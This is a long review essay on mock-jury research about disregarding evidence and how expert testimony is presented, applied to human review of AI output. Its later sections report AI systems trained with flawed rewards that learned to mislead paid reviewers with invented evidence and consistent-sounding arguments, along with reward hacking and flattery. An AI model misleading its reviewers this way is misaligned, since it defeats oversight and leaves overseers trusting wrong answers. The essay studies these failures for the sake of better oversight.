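Most of these accounts assume that people try to follow the instruction, but Kassin and Sommers doubted this. They proposed that jurors want a just verdict, which to jurors means an accurate one, and will use any evidence they consider relevant and reliable, whatever the rules say. This would explain why the ruling about the inaudible tape worked so much better than the ruling about the missing warrant, because a clear confession is just as informative without a warrant, while an inaudible one doesn't help identify the murderer.

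Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally "Biased"*, extend this idea beyond juries. In a classic demonstration of hindsight bias, people learn the answer to a multiple-choice question and then overestimate how many others would choose it. Psychologists had usually concluded that people cannot set aside what they know. When Dietvorst and Simonsohn asked participants whether using the answer would make their estimates more accurate, about 70 percent said it would, so these participants had little reason to try to ignore it.

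In their third study, Dietvorst and Simonsohn asked people whether they would use the correct answer, if they had it, to predict another person's response. They then gave the answer to randomly chosen participants. Only those who had said they would use it showed hindsight bias.

Their fourth study used the wiretap case again, with 571 participants, and reproduced the difference between the unreliable recording and the illegal one. Jurors' desire to use the recording statistically accounted for that difference. In another version, the judge explained what would happen if courts allowed searches without warrants, and guilty votes fell. Chicago Booth's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know* adds that the more detailed the explanation, the more likely jurors were to disregard the evidence.

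Persuasion is a sensible remedy when people are unwilling to ignore something. A judge can explain the purpose of the rule, and an AI company can show its reviewers cases in which the forbidden information led to mistakes. If people are unable to ignore it, explanations won't help, and the remedy is to keep the material from them or give the decision to someone who has not seen it. A company that confuses the two problems might give long explanations to reviewers who already agree with the rule, or build an elaborate system to hide information that its reviewers would have ignored if someone had told them why they should.

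Dietvorst and Simonsohn provide strong evidence that people can sometimes ignore what they know, but weaker evidence that unwillingness explains most failures. People in the third study were not randomly assigned to want or not want the information, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Asking people beforehand may also have made those who said no feel bound to act consistently with their answer. And a quiz answer is a single fact that someone can easily set aside, unlike a confession that has affected how they interpreted an hour of testimony.

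The experiments with judges are harder to explain by unwillingness alone. In the contract dispute, a conversation that the judges had excluded still swayed them, and those who offered to withdraw presumably wanted to follow the rule but doubted that they could. Still, a judge can respect the attorney-client privilege and be reluctant to award a producer credit to someone who has admitted never asking for it, so inability and unwillingness may both affect the same judge.

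Reviewers in AI oversight should be more willing to disregard unreliable material than people were in the wiretap case. A reviewer who learns that an explanation is unreliable usually has good reason to ignore it, because using it would make the verdict worse. Reviewers are more likely to be unwilling when the information is accurate and someone wants it ignored for another reason. For example, a company may ask raters to score an answer without regard to which system wrote it. A rater who knows that one system is usually better may reasonably think that this knowledge makes the rating more accurate.

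### Suspicion about motives

Steven Fein and colleagues tried a different approach in 1997, giving jurors a reason to distrust whoever had introduced the evidence. In one study, the inadmissible material came from the press, and jurors also read an article in which the defense attorney questioned the newspapers' motives for printing it. In the other, a prosecutor's question brought out inadmissible hearsay. The defense attorney objected that the prosecutor had asked it knowing that the answer would be inadmissible. The judge told the jury to disregard the answer and added that lawyers sometimes introduce such evidence in a "deliberate attempt to manipulate the jury's thinking."

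Jurors who heard these remarks reached verdicts similar to those of jurors who had never heard the hearsay. They also rated the hearsay as less likely to be true than did jurors who received only the ordinary instruction. This suggests that suspicion works much like a ruling that evidence is unreliable, by making people think the evidence is worth less. If so, it would do little to help people set aside evidence they still believe.

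Hougham points out that two authority figures raised the suspicion immediately after the testimony, so participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Sandberg and colleagues observe that a judge in a real trial could not voice such a suspicion, because judges must appear impartial.

Companies that run AI oversight are free to make reviewers suspicious of the systems they review, but Fein's other work suggests that people who become suspicious may start to see ulterior motives in everyone involved. A reviewer who distrusts an agent's misleading request might also reject its honest ones, or stop believing the monitor that reported the problem.

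### A package of four interventions

In 2024, Sandberg and colleagues combined several of these ideas. All their mock jurors read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defense. In the first study, all 322 participants also learned of an old conviction and received the judge's instruction to disregard it. The researchers then added or left out each of four interventions:

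- The defense attorney questioned why the prosecution had mentioned the conviction, and suggested that its case was weak.
- The judge explained that the conviction was too old to be of much relevance.
- Jurors committed themselves at the start to disregarding inadmissible evidence.
- Jurors gave advice to help future jurors disregard such evidence.

The last two came from persuasion research, which found that people tend to act consistently with earlier commitments and to cooperate more with organizations that have asked for their advice.

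Each of the four interventions was either present or absent, which made 16 groups of about 20 people. None of the interventions had a significant effect on its own, and the effect of explaining why the conviction was inadmissible was slightly in the wrong direction. The only significant result was the interaction of all four (*p* = 0.03). Sandberg and colleagues reported 60 percent "not guilty" votes with all four interventions and 48 percent with none.

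The four-way interaction is weak support for the package. The analysis tested 15 effects without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent. Also, with the coding Sandberg and colleagues used, a four-way interaction compares people who received none, two or four of the interventions with people who received one or three, so it does not directly compare the full package with nothing.

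Their second study made the direct comparison, with 624 new participants in four groups.

| What jurors received | Guilty votes |
|---|---|
| No mention of the old conviction | 43.5% |
| The conviction, without objection | 44.7% |
| The conviction and the judge's instruction | 46.5% |
| The conviction, the instruction and the package | 37.2% |

The four groups did not differ significantly overall (*p* = 0.371). The package group convicted less often than the group with the instruction alone, but this difference was significant only in a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.049, compared with 0.098 two-tailed), which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction. Sandberg and colleagues had predicted the direction, so a one-tailed test is defensible, but a barely significant result is weak evidence. The study also had no attention checks, and participants spent an average of just over eight minutes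 on it.

The more basic problem is that the old conviction had no detectable effect. Jurors who learned about it without objection convicted only 1.2 percentage points more often than jurors who never heard of it (*p* = 0.823), so there was hardly any bias for the package to remove. Yet the conviction rate in the package group was 6.3 points lower than among jurors who never heard of the old conviction. If that difference is real, the package did something other than help jurors disregard the old conviction. It may have made them more lenient, since it included a lawyer's argument that the prosecution had a weak case.

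An AI company could make the same mistake if it tested a new instruction only on bad outputs. An instruction that made reviewers reject more outputs, good and bad alike, would lower the false acceptance rate without making them better at ignoring a misleading explanation.

### Four instructions against a confession

*Who is afraid of the pink elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2026), a larger project that recruited 1,432 Americans online, also found that prior convictions did not bias jurors. Participants listened to an evenly balanced case about an employee accused of stealing $5,200 from a safe. Some also heard about the defendant's past from a coworker or a police officer, in five versions ranging from vague suspicions about earlier thefts to several convictions. None of the five versions significantly changed the verdicts. Engel and colleagues say in their 2024 working paper that they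 had expected a strong bias and kept repeating the experiment because they could not find one.

A wiretapped phone call in which the defendant admitted stealing the money multiplied the odds of a guilty vote (guilty votes divided by not-guilty votes) by 12.5, and by 17 when the charge also included arson.

The researchers then tested four instructions on the theft case. One was a plain order to disregard the call. The "normative" instruction explained that recording it without a warrant had violated the defendant's constitutional rights. The "neutralize" instruction acknowledged that disregarding information is difficult and asked jurors to try to keep it from biasing them. In the "incentive" version, jurors could earn 50 cents by reaching the same verdict as most participants who had not heard the call. The guilty rates below are calculated from the odds in the working paper.

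| Condition | Guilty votes | Odds ratio against the call with no instruction | Odds ratio against no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 56% | – | – |
| Call, no instruction | 94% | – | 12.52 |
| Plain order | 82% | 0.29 | 3.63 |
| Normative | 83% | 0.30 | 3.70 |
| Incentive | 75% | 0.19 | 2.40 |
| Neutralize | 75% | 0.18 | 2.31 |

All four instructions significantly reduced guilty votes, but with each of them the rate stayed significantly higher than without the call. Measured in percentage points, the plain order and the normative instruction removed about 30 percent of the confession's influence, and the other two removed about half. These shares depend on the scale, because a rate of 94 percent is already close to the maximum. Measured in log odds, which have no maximum, the first two instructions removed about half of the influence and the other two about two thirds.

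The experiment does not show that any of the more elaborate instructions works better than a plain order. Each group had about 88 people, so a gap of seven or eight points could easily be chance. The normative instruction explained the reason for the rule but did no better than the plain order, which seems to conflict with Dietvorst and Simonsohn's result. One possible explanation is that the judge in their study described the consequences of allowing illegal searches, while the judge in this experiment described only the violation of the defendant's rights. People may not be more willing to follow a rule when they hear that it protects a man who has admitted to theft.

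Some of the comparisons are also between groups that were not randomly assigned. Engel and colleagues collected their data in five waves. The theft case without the call came from the first wave, the call without an instruction from the fourth, and the four instructions from the fifth. Differences between these samples could have made the instructions look more or less effective than they were. The evidence for the call's effect is stronger, because in the fourth wave the researchers randomly assigned people to hear the arson case with or without the call.

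The 75 percent conviction rate cannot show that participants tried to ignore the confession and failed, even though they were paid to ignore it. Among jurors who had not heard the call, 56 percent voted guilty, so a participant who predicted this correctly would have earned the bonus by convicting. Paying participants to estimate accurately what share of the unexposed jurors had convicted would better test whether people are unwilling or unable to disregard the confession.

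Engel and colleagues also tried the four instructions on jurors who had heard a coworker mention the defendant's earlier conviction, which had not biased them. Of those who received the neutralize instruction, 40 percent voted guilty, compared with 56 percent of those who had heard nothing about his past. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it is what Wilson and Brekke's account would predict if people correct for a bias they don't have. Asking reviewers to resist a persuasive AI explanation carries the same risk of overcorrection when the explanation has not swayed them. A company would notice this only if it also checked how many good outputs reviewers had begun to reject.

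## How does an expert's presentation of evidence change verdicts?

Instructions to disregard are for material that should not count at all, but reviewers are supposed to use most AI-generated material. The danger is that its presentation will lead them to give it the wrong weight. Courts have this problem with expert witnesses. A biologist who testifies about a DNA sample knows far more about it than the jurors, who cannot repeat the analysis and might not recognize a bad one. Jurors therefore have to decide how much to believe partly from surface signs, such as a doctorate, an assured manner or a clear explanation. A reviewer who reads an AI agent's account of why a change to unfamiliar code is safe is in much the same position, although jurors usually also hear the opposing lawyer question the witness.

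The elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory of persuasion, distinguishes between weighing a message's content carefully and relying on cues and existing beliefs. Curley, Munro and Dror (2022), in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, use it to explain why bias may matter more when the evidence is ambiguous. People tend to examine the evidence when they have enough knowledge and interest, and otherwise to process it superficially. If so, an expert's manner should have the most influence on jurors who struggle to understand the testimony.

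### The same evidence from a clearer expert

In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three online mock jury studies with a total of 1,853 participants. Participants read about a highway patrol officer on trial for murdering a college student, in which an expert testified that DNA on the student's car door handle was the officer's. In the first two studies, the researchers kept the expert's explanation the same and changed the expert, who had either a doctorate or a bachelor's degree and had either processed the sample or only supervised the lab. In the second study, they also varied whether the expert was a man or a woman.

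These differences affected what jurors thought of the expert more than how they voted. A doctorate raised the expert's perceived expertise in all three studies but never significantly changed verdicts. Jurors in the first study convicted more often when the expert had been closer to the evidence, but the second study did not reproduce this. The expert's gender had no effect on verdicts.

Jurors also rated how satisfying they found the explanation from 1 to 7, and higher ratings predicted guilty verdicts in each study. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by 1.88 in the first study, 1.53 in the second and 1.44 in the third. But jurors may have found the testimony against the officer more satisfying because they already thought he was guilty. The researchers also asked for the verdict before the ratings, so jurors who had just voted guilty had a motive to rate the evidence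 they had relied on highly.

The third study, with 738 participants, tested cause and effect by rewriting the testimony. In both versions, which were 856 and 847 words long, the expert reached the same conclusion on the same basis. In the new version, the expert sounded more casual and less confident, explained things less clearly, and spoke less fluently, with "like" added throughout the answers. Average satisfaction was 6.06 with the original testimony and 5.67 with the new version. Jurors also thought the clearer expert knew more, but they were not significantly more likely to convict.

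Gittings and colleagues found that clearer testimony had an indirect effect on verdicts through perceived expertise. The clearer testimony raised perceived expertise by 0.35 points, and each point was associated with an increase of 0.32 in the log odds of a guilty vote. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 0.11 in the log odds (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20), which raises the odds of conviction by about 12 percent. A conviction rate of 50 percent would become about 53 percent.

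Only the first step rests on random assignment. The second is a correlation between expertise ratings and verdicts, and it has the same weakness as the correlation with satisfaction because jurors rated the expert after voting. The expertise scale also included questions about whether the testimony had helped jurors understand the DNA evidence and whether they would hire the expert, so it partly measured general approval. The indirect effect is consistent with clear delivery leading to convictions, but it does not establish that clear delivery causes them.

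The lack of a direct effect is not strong evidence either. If each additional point of satisfaction really does multiply the odds of conviction by 1.44, the 0.39-point difference between the two versions would multiply the odds by about 1.15, raising a conviction rate of 50 percent to between 53 and 54 percent. With about 370 people in each group, the standard error of the difference in conviction rates would be nearly 4 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed such an effect. Gittings and colleagues also think the contrast was too mild, since jurors were fairly satisfied even with the muddled expert.

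The study's strongest finding is that people take clear and confident delivery as a sign of knowledge even when the content is the same. Confidence, clarity and fluency all changed together, so the study cannot show which feature is responsible. This matters for AI oversight because a clear explanation, unlike a confident tone, can help a reviewer find a mistake in it. The jurors read the testimony rather than hearing it, which makes the study a less realistic model of a trial but more relevant to AI review, where reviewers read an agent's report.

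### Cautious wording for a match

Firearms examiners compare microscopic marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether a particular gun fired them. They traditionally testified to a definite match. After scientific bodies criticized this as subjective and poorly tested, some judges and the US Department of Justice required more cautious wording. Lawyers had reason to expect the wording to matter. Stetson University's *Words Count* (2025) describes Elizabeth Loftus's experiment in which people who had watched the same car crash gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on the verb in the question, such as "smashed" or "hit".

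Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, tested how 1,420 participants responded to seven versions of a firearm examiner's conclusion. In the mock case, a masked man fired a shot into the floor while trying to rob a convenience store. Two days later, police stopped the defendant's car and took a 9-millimeter handgun, which the examiner compared with the bullet from the store. The results below come from Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, who repeated the experiment with a language model in place of the jurors and printed the human results for comparison.

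| Examiner's conclusion | Guilty votes | Average estimate that the defendant fired the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 21% | 38% |
| The gun "cannot be excluded" | 39% | 59% |
| Markings "consistent with" the gun | 55% | 66% |
| Identified "to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | 55% | 68% |
| Identified, meaning "more likely than not" | 60% | 70% |
| Identified, without qualification | 61% | 69% |
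| Identified, in the Justice Department's wording | 62% | 69% |

The five versions of a match, from "consistent with" downward, did not differ significantly. Each group had about 200 people, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points but is unlikely to have missed a large one. The most worrying result is that 60 percent of jurors voted to convict when the examiner said only that a match was more likely than not. That wording leaves plenty of room for reasonable doubt, and the jurors had little other evidence against the defendant.

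In that version, the examiner first said that he had identified the bullet and then explained what this meant. Jurors may have treated the identification as the conclusion and the explanation as a formality. But this cannot be the whole reason cautious wording failed, because in the "consistent with" version the examiner did not mention an identification, and 55 percent still convicted.

Of the wordings for a possible link, only "cannot be excluded" lowered the conviction rate. The examiner in this version also reported weaker findings, with only "some agreement" between the individual marks, so jurors may have been responding sensibly to the substance of the testimony as well as its wording.

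A follow-up, the second experiment in Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025), *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, produced the same pattern. In it, 47.3 percent of mock jurors convicted after hearing an identification, 47.6 percent after hearing "consistent with" and 32.7 percent after hearing "cannot exclude". Stetson University takes these figures from a July 2025 ruling by an Illinois judge. Partly because of them, the judge barred a firearms examiner's opinion and let the prosecution show only that the cartridge cases were all of the same caliber.

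In the fingerprint experiments reported in *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence*, people gave the same weight to very strong and more moderate statements that the defendant had left the print, but less weight to a conclusion that stopped short of naming him as the source. Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018), in *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, found that participants treated a strong statistical match much like a categorical one. Participants discounted the weaker statistical evidence but otherwise did not distinguish between prints with different match probabilities.

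These results do not contradict those of Gittings and colleagues, because Gittings and colleagues changed the expert's manner and kept the claim the same, while the firearms experiments mostly changed the strength of the claim. Jurors in the firearms experiments erred by overlooking a qualification that should have affected their verdict.

Researchers at CSAFE, a forensic statistics research center, led the 2020 study. The center quotes their view that there is also reason for optimism, because experts can describe their conclusions more cautiously without losing credibility or convictions. This is less reassuring in AI training. If reviewers overlook qualifications, a system could add "this is more likely than not to be safe" to a bad recommendation and lose few approvals. It would meet a rule requiring it to state its uncertainty, but reviewers would still approve too much.

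### Does cross-examination help?

Courts rely on cross-examination, in which the opposing lawyer questions a witness, to expose weak expert testimony. In their second experiment, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier gave 1,260 participants the same robbery case with three possible conclusions, and some also read a cross-examination of the examiner. According to Pompedda and colleagues, who used the same case materials, the lawyer established that the method depended on personal judgment and had no formal rule for what counts as a match. The examiner also claimed never to have made an error and did not know about a prominent government report that questioned the method.

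The cross-examination did not consistently lead jurors to discount the firearms evidence. In the fingerprint experiment in *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence*, cross-examination also had no impact, whichever conclusion the examiner gave. Perhaps the witness's answers were part of the problem, because an examiner's claim of a zero error rate might reassure a juror even though it would alarm a scientist.

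*Juror Certainty about Firearms Evidence* (Cooper, Scanlon and Shooter, 2025) found the opposite. Its 114 participants rated their certainty about an examiner's statements from 0 to 100. A cross-examination that drew on scientific criticism of firearms evidence lowered their certainty, and it stayed lower after the examiner's own side replied that courts routinely accept such evidence. The study was much smaller. It also measured certainty about the evidence instead of verdicts, and jurors who become less certain about a match may still be certain enough to convict.

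The kind of questioning may matter too. Pompedda and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Austin and Kovera in which scientifically informed cross-examination helped people notice specific flaws in research, such as a missing control group. Questions that point to a flaw people can understand may be more effective than questions that cast doubt on a whole field. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony* reports that testimony from a defense expert significantly reduced guilty verdicts in another firearms study.

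### Likelihood ratios and the words for them

If jurors overlook verbal qualifications, experts could give them numbers. Many forensic scientists favor the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two explanations:

*likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the suspect's shoe made the print) / P(evidence, if another shoe made it)*

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) gives the rule for using an expert's likelihood ratio. The juror starts with the odds suggested by the other evidence, called the prior odds, and multiplies them by that ratio. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect's shoe made a print at 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. An expert then testifies that the similarities between the shoe and the print are 4.5 times more likely if the suspect's shoe made the print than if another shoe did. The new odds are 4.5 to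 10, a probability of about 31 percent.

A juror can easily mistake the ratio for the odds that the shoe made the print. The juror would then put those odds at 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent, and ignore everything else known about the case. Psychologists call this the source probability error. Ruling out most other shoes makes the suspect's more likely to be the source, even if many shoes in the city would leave a similar print. Dismissing the evidence as worthless because of those other shoes is the opposite mistake, called the defense attorney's fallacy.

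In *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, Perkins describes experiments in which the psychologist Kristy Martire gave mock jurors likelihood ratios of 4.5, 450 and 495,000, or the phrases that a professional association recommends for them. The ratio of 4.5 made jurors think the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty, as it should, but the corresponding phrase, "weak or limited" support, made them think him less likely to be. Perhaps they inferred that the prosecution had no stronger evidence to offer.

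Martire's jurors also found likelihood ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating, although the second is more than a thousand times the first. Whether this is a mistake depends on the rest of the case. If the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 10, the two ratios raise the probability of guilt to 98 percent and almost 100 percent, a difference that would rarely change a verdict. If the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, as when police find a suspect by searching a large database, the probabilities are about 4 percent and 98 percent. Jurors who treat a ratio of 450 like one of 495,000 would then convict someone who is probably innocent.

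People also use the same verbal label for very different numbers. On the scale Martire tested, "very strong" corresponded to 495,000. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* cites a statistical guide in which "very strong" means anything from 30 to 100. An AI system that reports "very strong evidence" of safety tells its reviewer little unless both use the same scale.

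*Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) compared three formats with 541 participants: a likelihood ratio, its verbal equivalent, and a random match probability, which is the chance that a sample from an unrelated source would match by coincidence. If the true source is certain to match, a random match probability of 1 in 1,000 means the same as a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

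Participants' verdicts reflected the strength of the DNA evidence in every format, but they reflected the strength of the shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave a random match probability. Participants gave the DNA evidence about the weight it should have had under a statistical model that allowed for coincidence, laboratory error and a frame-up, but they gave the shoeprints too little weight. Both mistakes described above were common. No format was best for everything, because participants also judged the evidence by their own beliefs about how reliable each kind was.

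Better explanations might help people understand likelihood ratios. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, point out that participants in most earlier experiments were never told what a likelihood ratio means. That may partly explain the poor results.

### Error rates and past performance

Another option is to tell jurors how often experts are wrong. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, gave 897 participants a robbery case in which either a fingerprint or a voice recording linked the defendant to the crime. The expert either declared a match or gave a likelihood ratio, and the judge's instructions either mentioned error rates or did not.

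The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher for fingerprint evidence than for voice evidence. Hearing an error rate cut those odds by about two thirds for fingerprints (an odds ratio of 0.32), which would lower a conviction rate of 60 percent to about 32 percent. It did not have this effect for voice evidence, which participants already distrusted. According to CSAFE's summary of the experiment (2020), error rates also did not reduce convictions when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio. An error rate seems to help mainly when an expert reports a definite match from a method people thought was nearly infallible.

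In *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022) compared likelihood ratios with examiners' past performance. Their 738 participants read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. Some received a likelihood ratio, which ranged from 5 to 5.5 million (the article also gives the top value as 550,000, apparently by mistake). Others learned how examiners had done on a test with 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs of prints. These results ranged from no better than chance to 99 correct judgments on each type of pair.

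Participants gave higher estimates of the defendant's guilt when the examiners were more accurate, but not when the likelihood ratio was larger. Of those who received a ratio, 92 percent could correctly identify it afterwards, so inattention does not explain the result, and they apparently did not know how to use the ratio.

The comparison somewhat favors past performance, because its lowest level made the evidence worthless, while a likelihood ratio of 5 still gives some support for a match. Jurors also have a good reason not to take very large ratios at face value. If examiners wrongly declare a match for 1 in every 100 pairs of prints from different people, a declared match cannot have a likelihood ratio above 100, however rare the pattern is. A juror who knows this can reasonably treat 5,500 and 5.5 million alike, but should still distinguish 5 from 5,500.

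In a second experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, with 499 participants, people who heard only the likelihood ratio of 5.5 million put the chance that the print was the defendant's at 84 percent on average. The average was 66 percent among those who also learned that examiners were right only 63 percent of the time. They were right to give the examiners' poor record more weight than the high likelihood ratio.

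However, those who received only the 63 percent record gave an average estimate of 62.8 percent, which suggests that many copied the accuracy figure, a form of the source probability error. Copying the figure does little harm when the prior odds are about even, but it can produce a badly wrong estimate when they are not. Suppose that a monitor correctly classifies 99 percent of both safe and dangerous actions by an AI agent, and that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Only about 9 percent of the actions it flags will be dangerous, but a reviewer who copied the accuracy figure would think that 99 percent were.

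An earlier study by Koehler and colleagues found that error rates had no effect on verdicts, but its participants read only a brief statement that the chance of human error was about 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that their own participants did better because they learned how researchers had tested the examiners.

### Can people tell strong evidence from weak evidence that is well presented?

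Across these experiments, jurors seem to sort expert testimony into three broad categories: a match, a possible link, and an inconclusive result. Wording changes verdicts when it moves testimony between categories. The phrase "cannot be excluded" did this, but jurors still treated "ballistic certainty" and "more likely than not" as a match. Such sorting would also explain why people treat a likelihood ratio of 450 much like one of 495,000. The expert's manner and credentials change what people think of the expert, but the evidence that they change verdicts is weak.

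People can tell strong evidence from weak under some conditions. They did so with DNA in all three formats, and with fingerprints when they knew how often examiners were right. But *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* describes a 2011 study by Smith and colleagues in which people distinguished strong from weak evidence when they saw it alone, but were less able to when it was part of a case. A reviewer usually sees an AI system's claims within a longer account, which is more like seeing evidence as part of a case.

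Expert evidence often lacks the information people need to judge the expert, though it can look complete. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined expert reports and testimony in an Australian case and found that they tended to omit or gloss over how able and consistent the experts were.

None of these experiments varied both the quality of the evidence and the quality of its delivery, so none fully answers the question. The DNA expert always had the same findings, and the firearms examiner always explained the method competently. A direct test would need four groups, one for each combination of strong or weak evidence and good or bad delivery. If good delivery raised convictions equally for strong and weak evidence, jurors could still tell the two apart, but if it raised convictions mainly for weak evidence, it would be hiding the flaws in that evidence.

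## Does AI-generated material mislead reviewers in practice?

Many experiments with AI-generated material study ordinary people who chat with an AI system about politics or money and have no duty to catch its mistakes. A reviewer knows that the material may be wrong, is often paid to judge it, and may have a source to check it against. These differences could make reviewers harder to mislead, so findings about ordinary people are only indirect evidence about reviewers.

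### How approval can rise without any gain in quality

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its reviewers approve 90 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones, so they approve 66 answers, 12 of them wrong. After the developer trains the system on these verdicts, it still gets 60 right, but its wrong answers are more convincing, and reviewers approve 55 percent of them. They now approve 76 answers, 22 of them wrong.

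The developer sees approval rise from 66 to 76 percent and may conclude that the system has improved. In fact, nothing has become more correct, and the share of approved answers that are wrong has risen from 18 to 29 percent. The arithmetic is

*approval rate = p × t + (1 − p) × w*

where *p* is the share of answers that are right, *t* is the share of right answers that reviewers approve, and *w* is the false acceptance rate. Raising *w* by 25 points added 10 points to the approval rate. To gain those 10 points through accuracy alone, the system would have had to get about 17 more questions right. On hard questions that may be beyond it, while writing a better defense of a wrong answer may be fairly easy.

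An AI system can learn to mislead reviewers without intending to. People are too slow to rate every output during training, so developers usually train a reward model, a second AI system that predicts what people would approve. The main system then produces many answers, and training makes the ones the reward model scores highly more likely. If some wrong answers contain invented quotations, and the reward model has learned from people who trust quotations, invented quotations will become more common.

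### An early test with paid reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people whose task was to check AI output. In one experiment, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers were hired through the freelancing site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which was too long to read properly in that time. Reviewers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

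In the other experiment, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem correctly. They could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

Reviewers judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

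| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers were wrong on 58.5 percent of two-choice questions, more than the 50 percent expected from guessing. They also accepted more of the wrong answers with complete confidence. Reviewers who judged programs were more cautious and mostly rated their confidence in the incorrect programs at 75 percent.

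Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work, so laziness does not explain their errors. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But training had changed the outputs. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which revealed that something was wrong. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more believable. Its programs also became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

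When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actually being correct, the resulting models misled reviewers far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, made the earlier models more misleading.

### Was the training realistic?

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that they found serious problems in this work's code when they tried to build on it. During training, the software had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model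 gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98 percent of the questions.

The critics then repaired the setup for the general reward model by giving both models the full stories, switching to a newer language model that could handle the length, and prompting it to reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. The original paper had presented its training as standard practice, but the critics argue that a developer would treat cutting the stories so heavily as a bug. According to ICLR Blogposts, the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators also work without seeing everything.

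The critics tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human reviewers. In the programming task, cutting affected only about a third of the problems. However, a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, which would also account for part of that result.

They also ran a check with the cut stories put back, keeping the newer model and the prompting. Accuracy stayed close to chance, and they no longer found "reward hacking", which they defined as the reward rising while accuracy falls. But this definition would miss the invented example above, where accuracy never falls. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance could still be learning to make wrong answers more convincing, and testing for that would require human reviewers.

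The criticism does not undermine one finding. The human reviewers had the full story and still accepted far more wrong answers after the system was trained. Better arguments can therefore mislead paid reviewers who are short of time. It is much less clear that ordinary training produces such arguments. The repaired experiment suggests that a system will learn to be right when it can be right and is rewarded for it. Otherwise, becoming more persuasive may be the only way to raise its score. The flawed experiment may therefore be closer to the tasks of scalable oversight than its critics acknowledge.

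Some evidence comes from real products, though it concerns users rather than paid reviewers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of human preference data in which people tended to prefer answers that matched their beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behavior in practice, but doubt that the same has happened with feedback from hired annotators.

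### Deceiving people who are paid to be right

Quiz takers who earn money for correct answers are closer to reviewers than ordinary readers are, because they want the truth, but they have not been asked to check another person's work. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 such quiz takers ten two-choice questions each, a mixture of trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, which was either a human who earned money for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input might not be helpful. They were not allowed to search the web.

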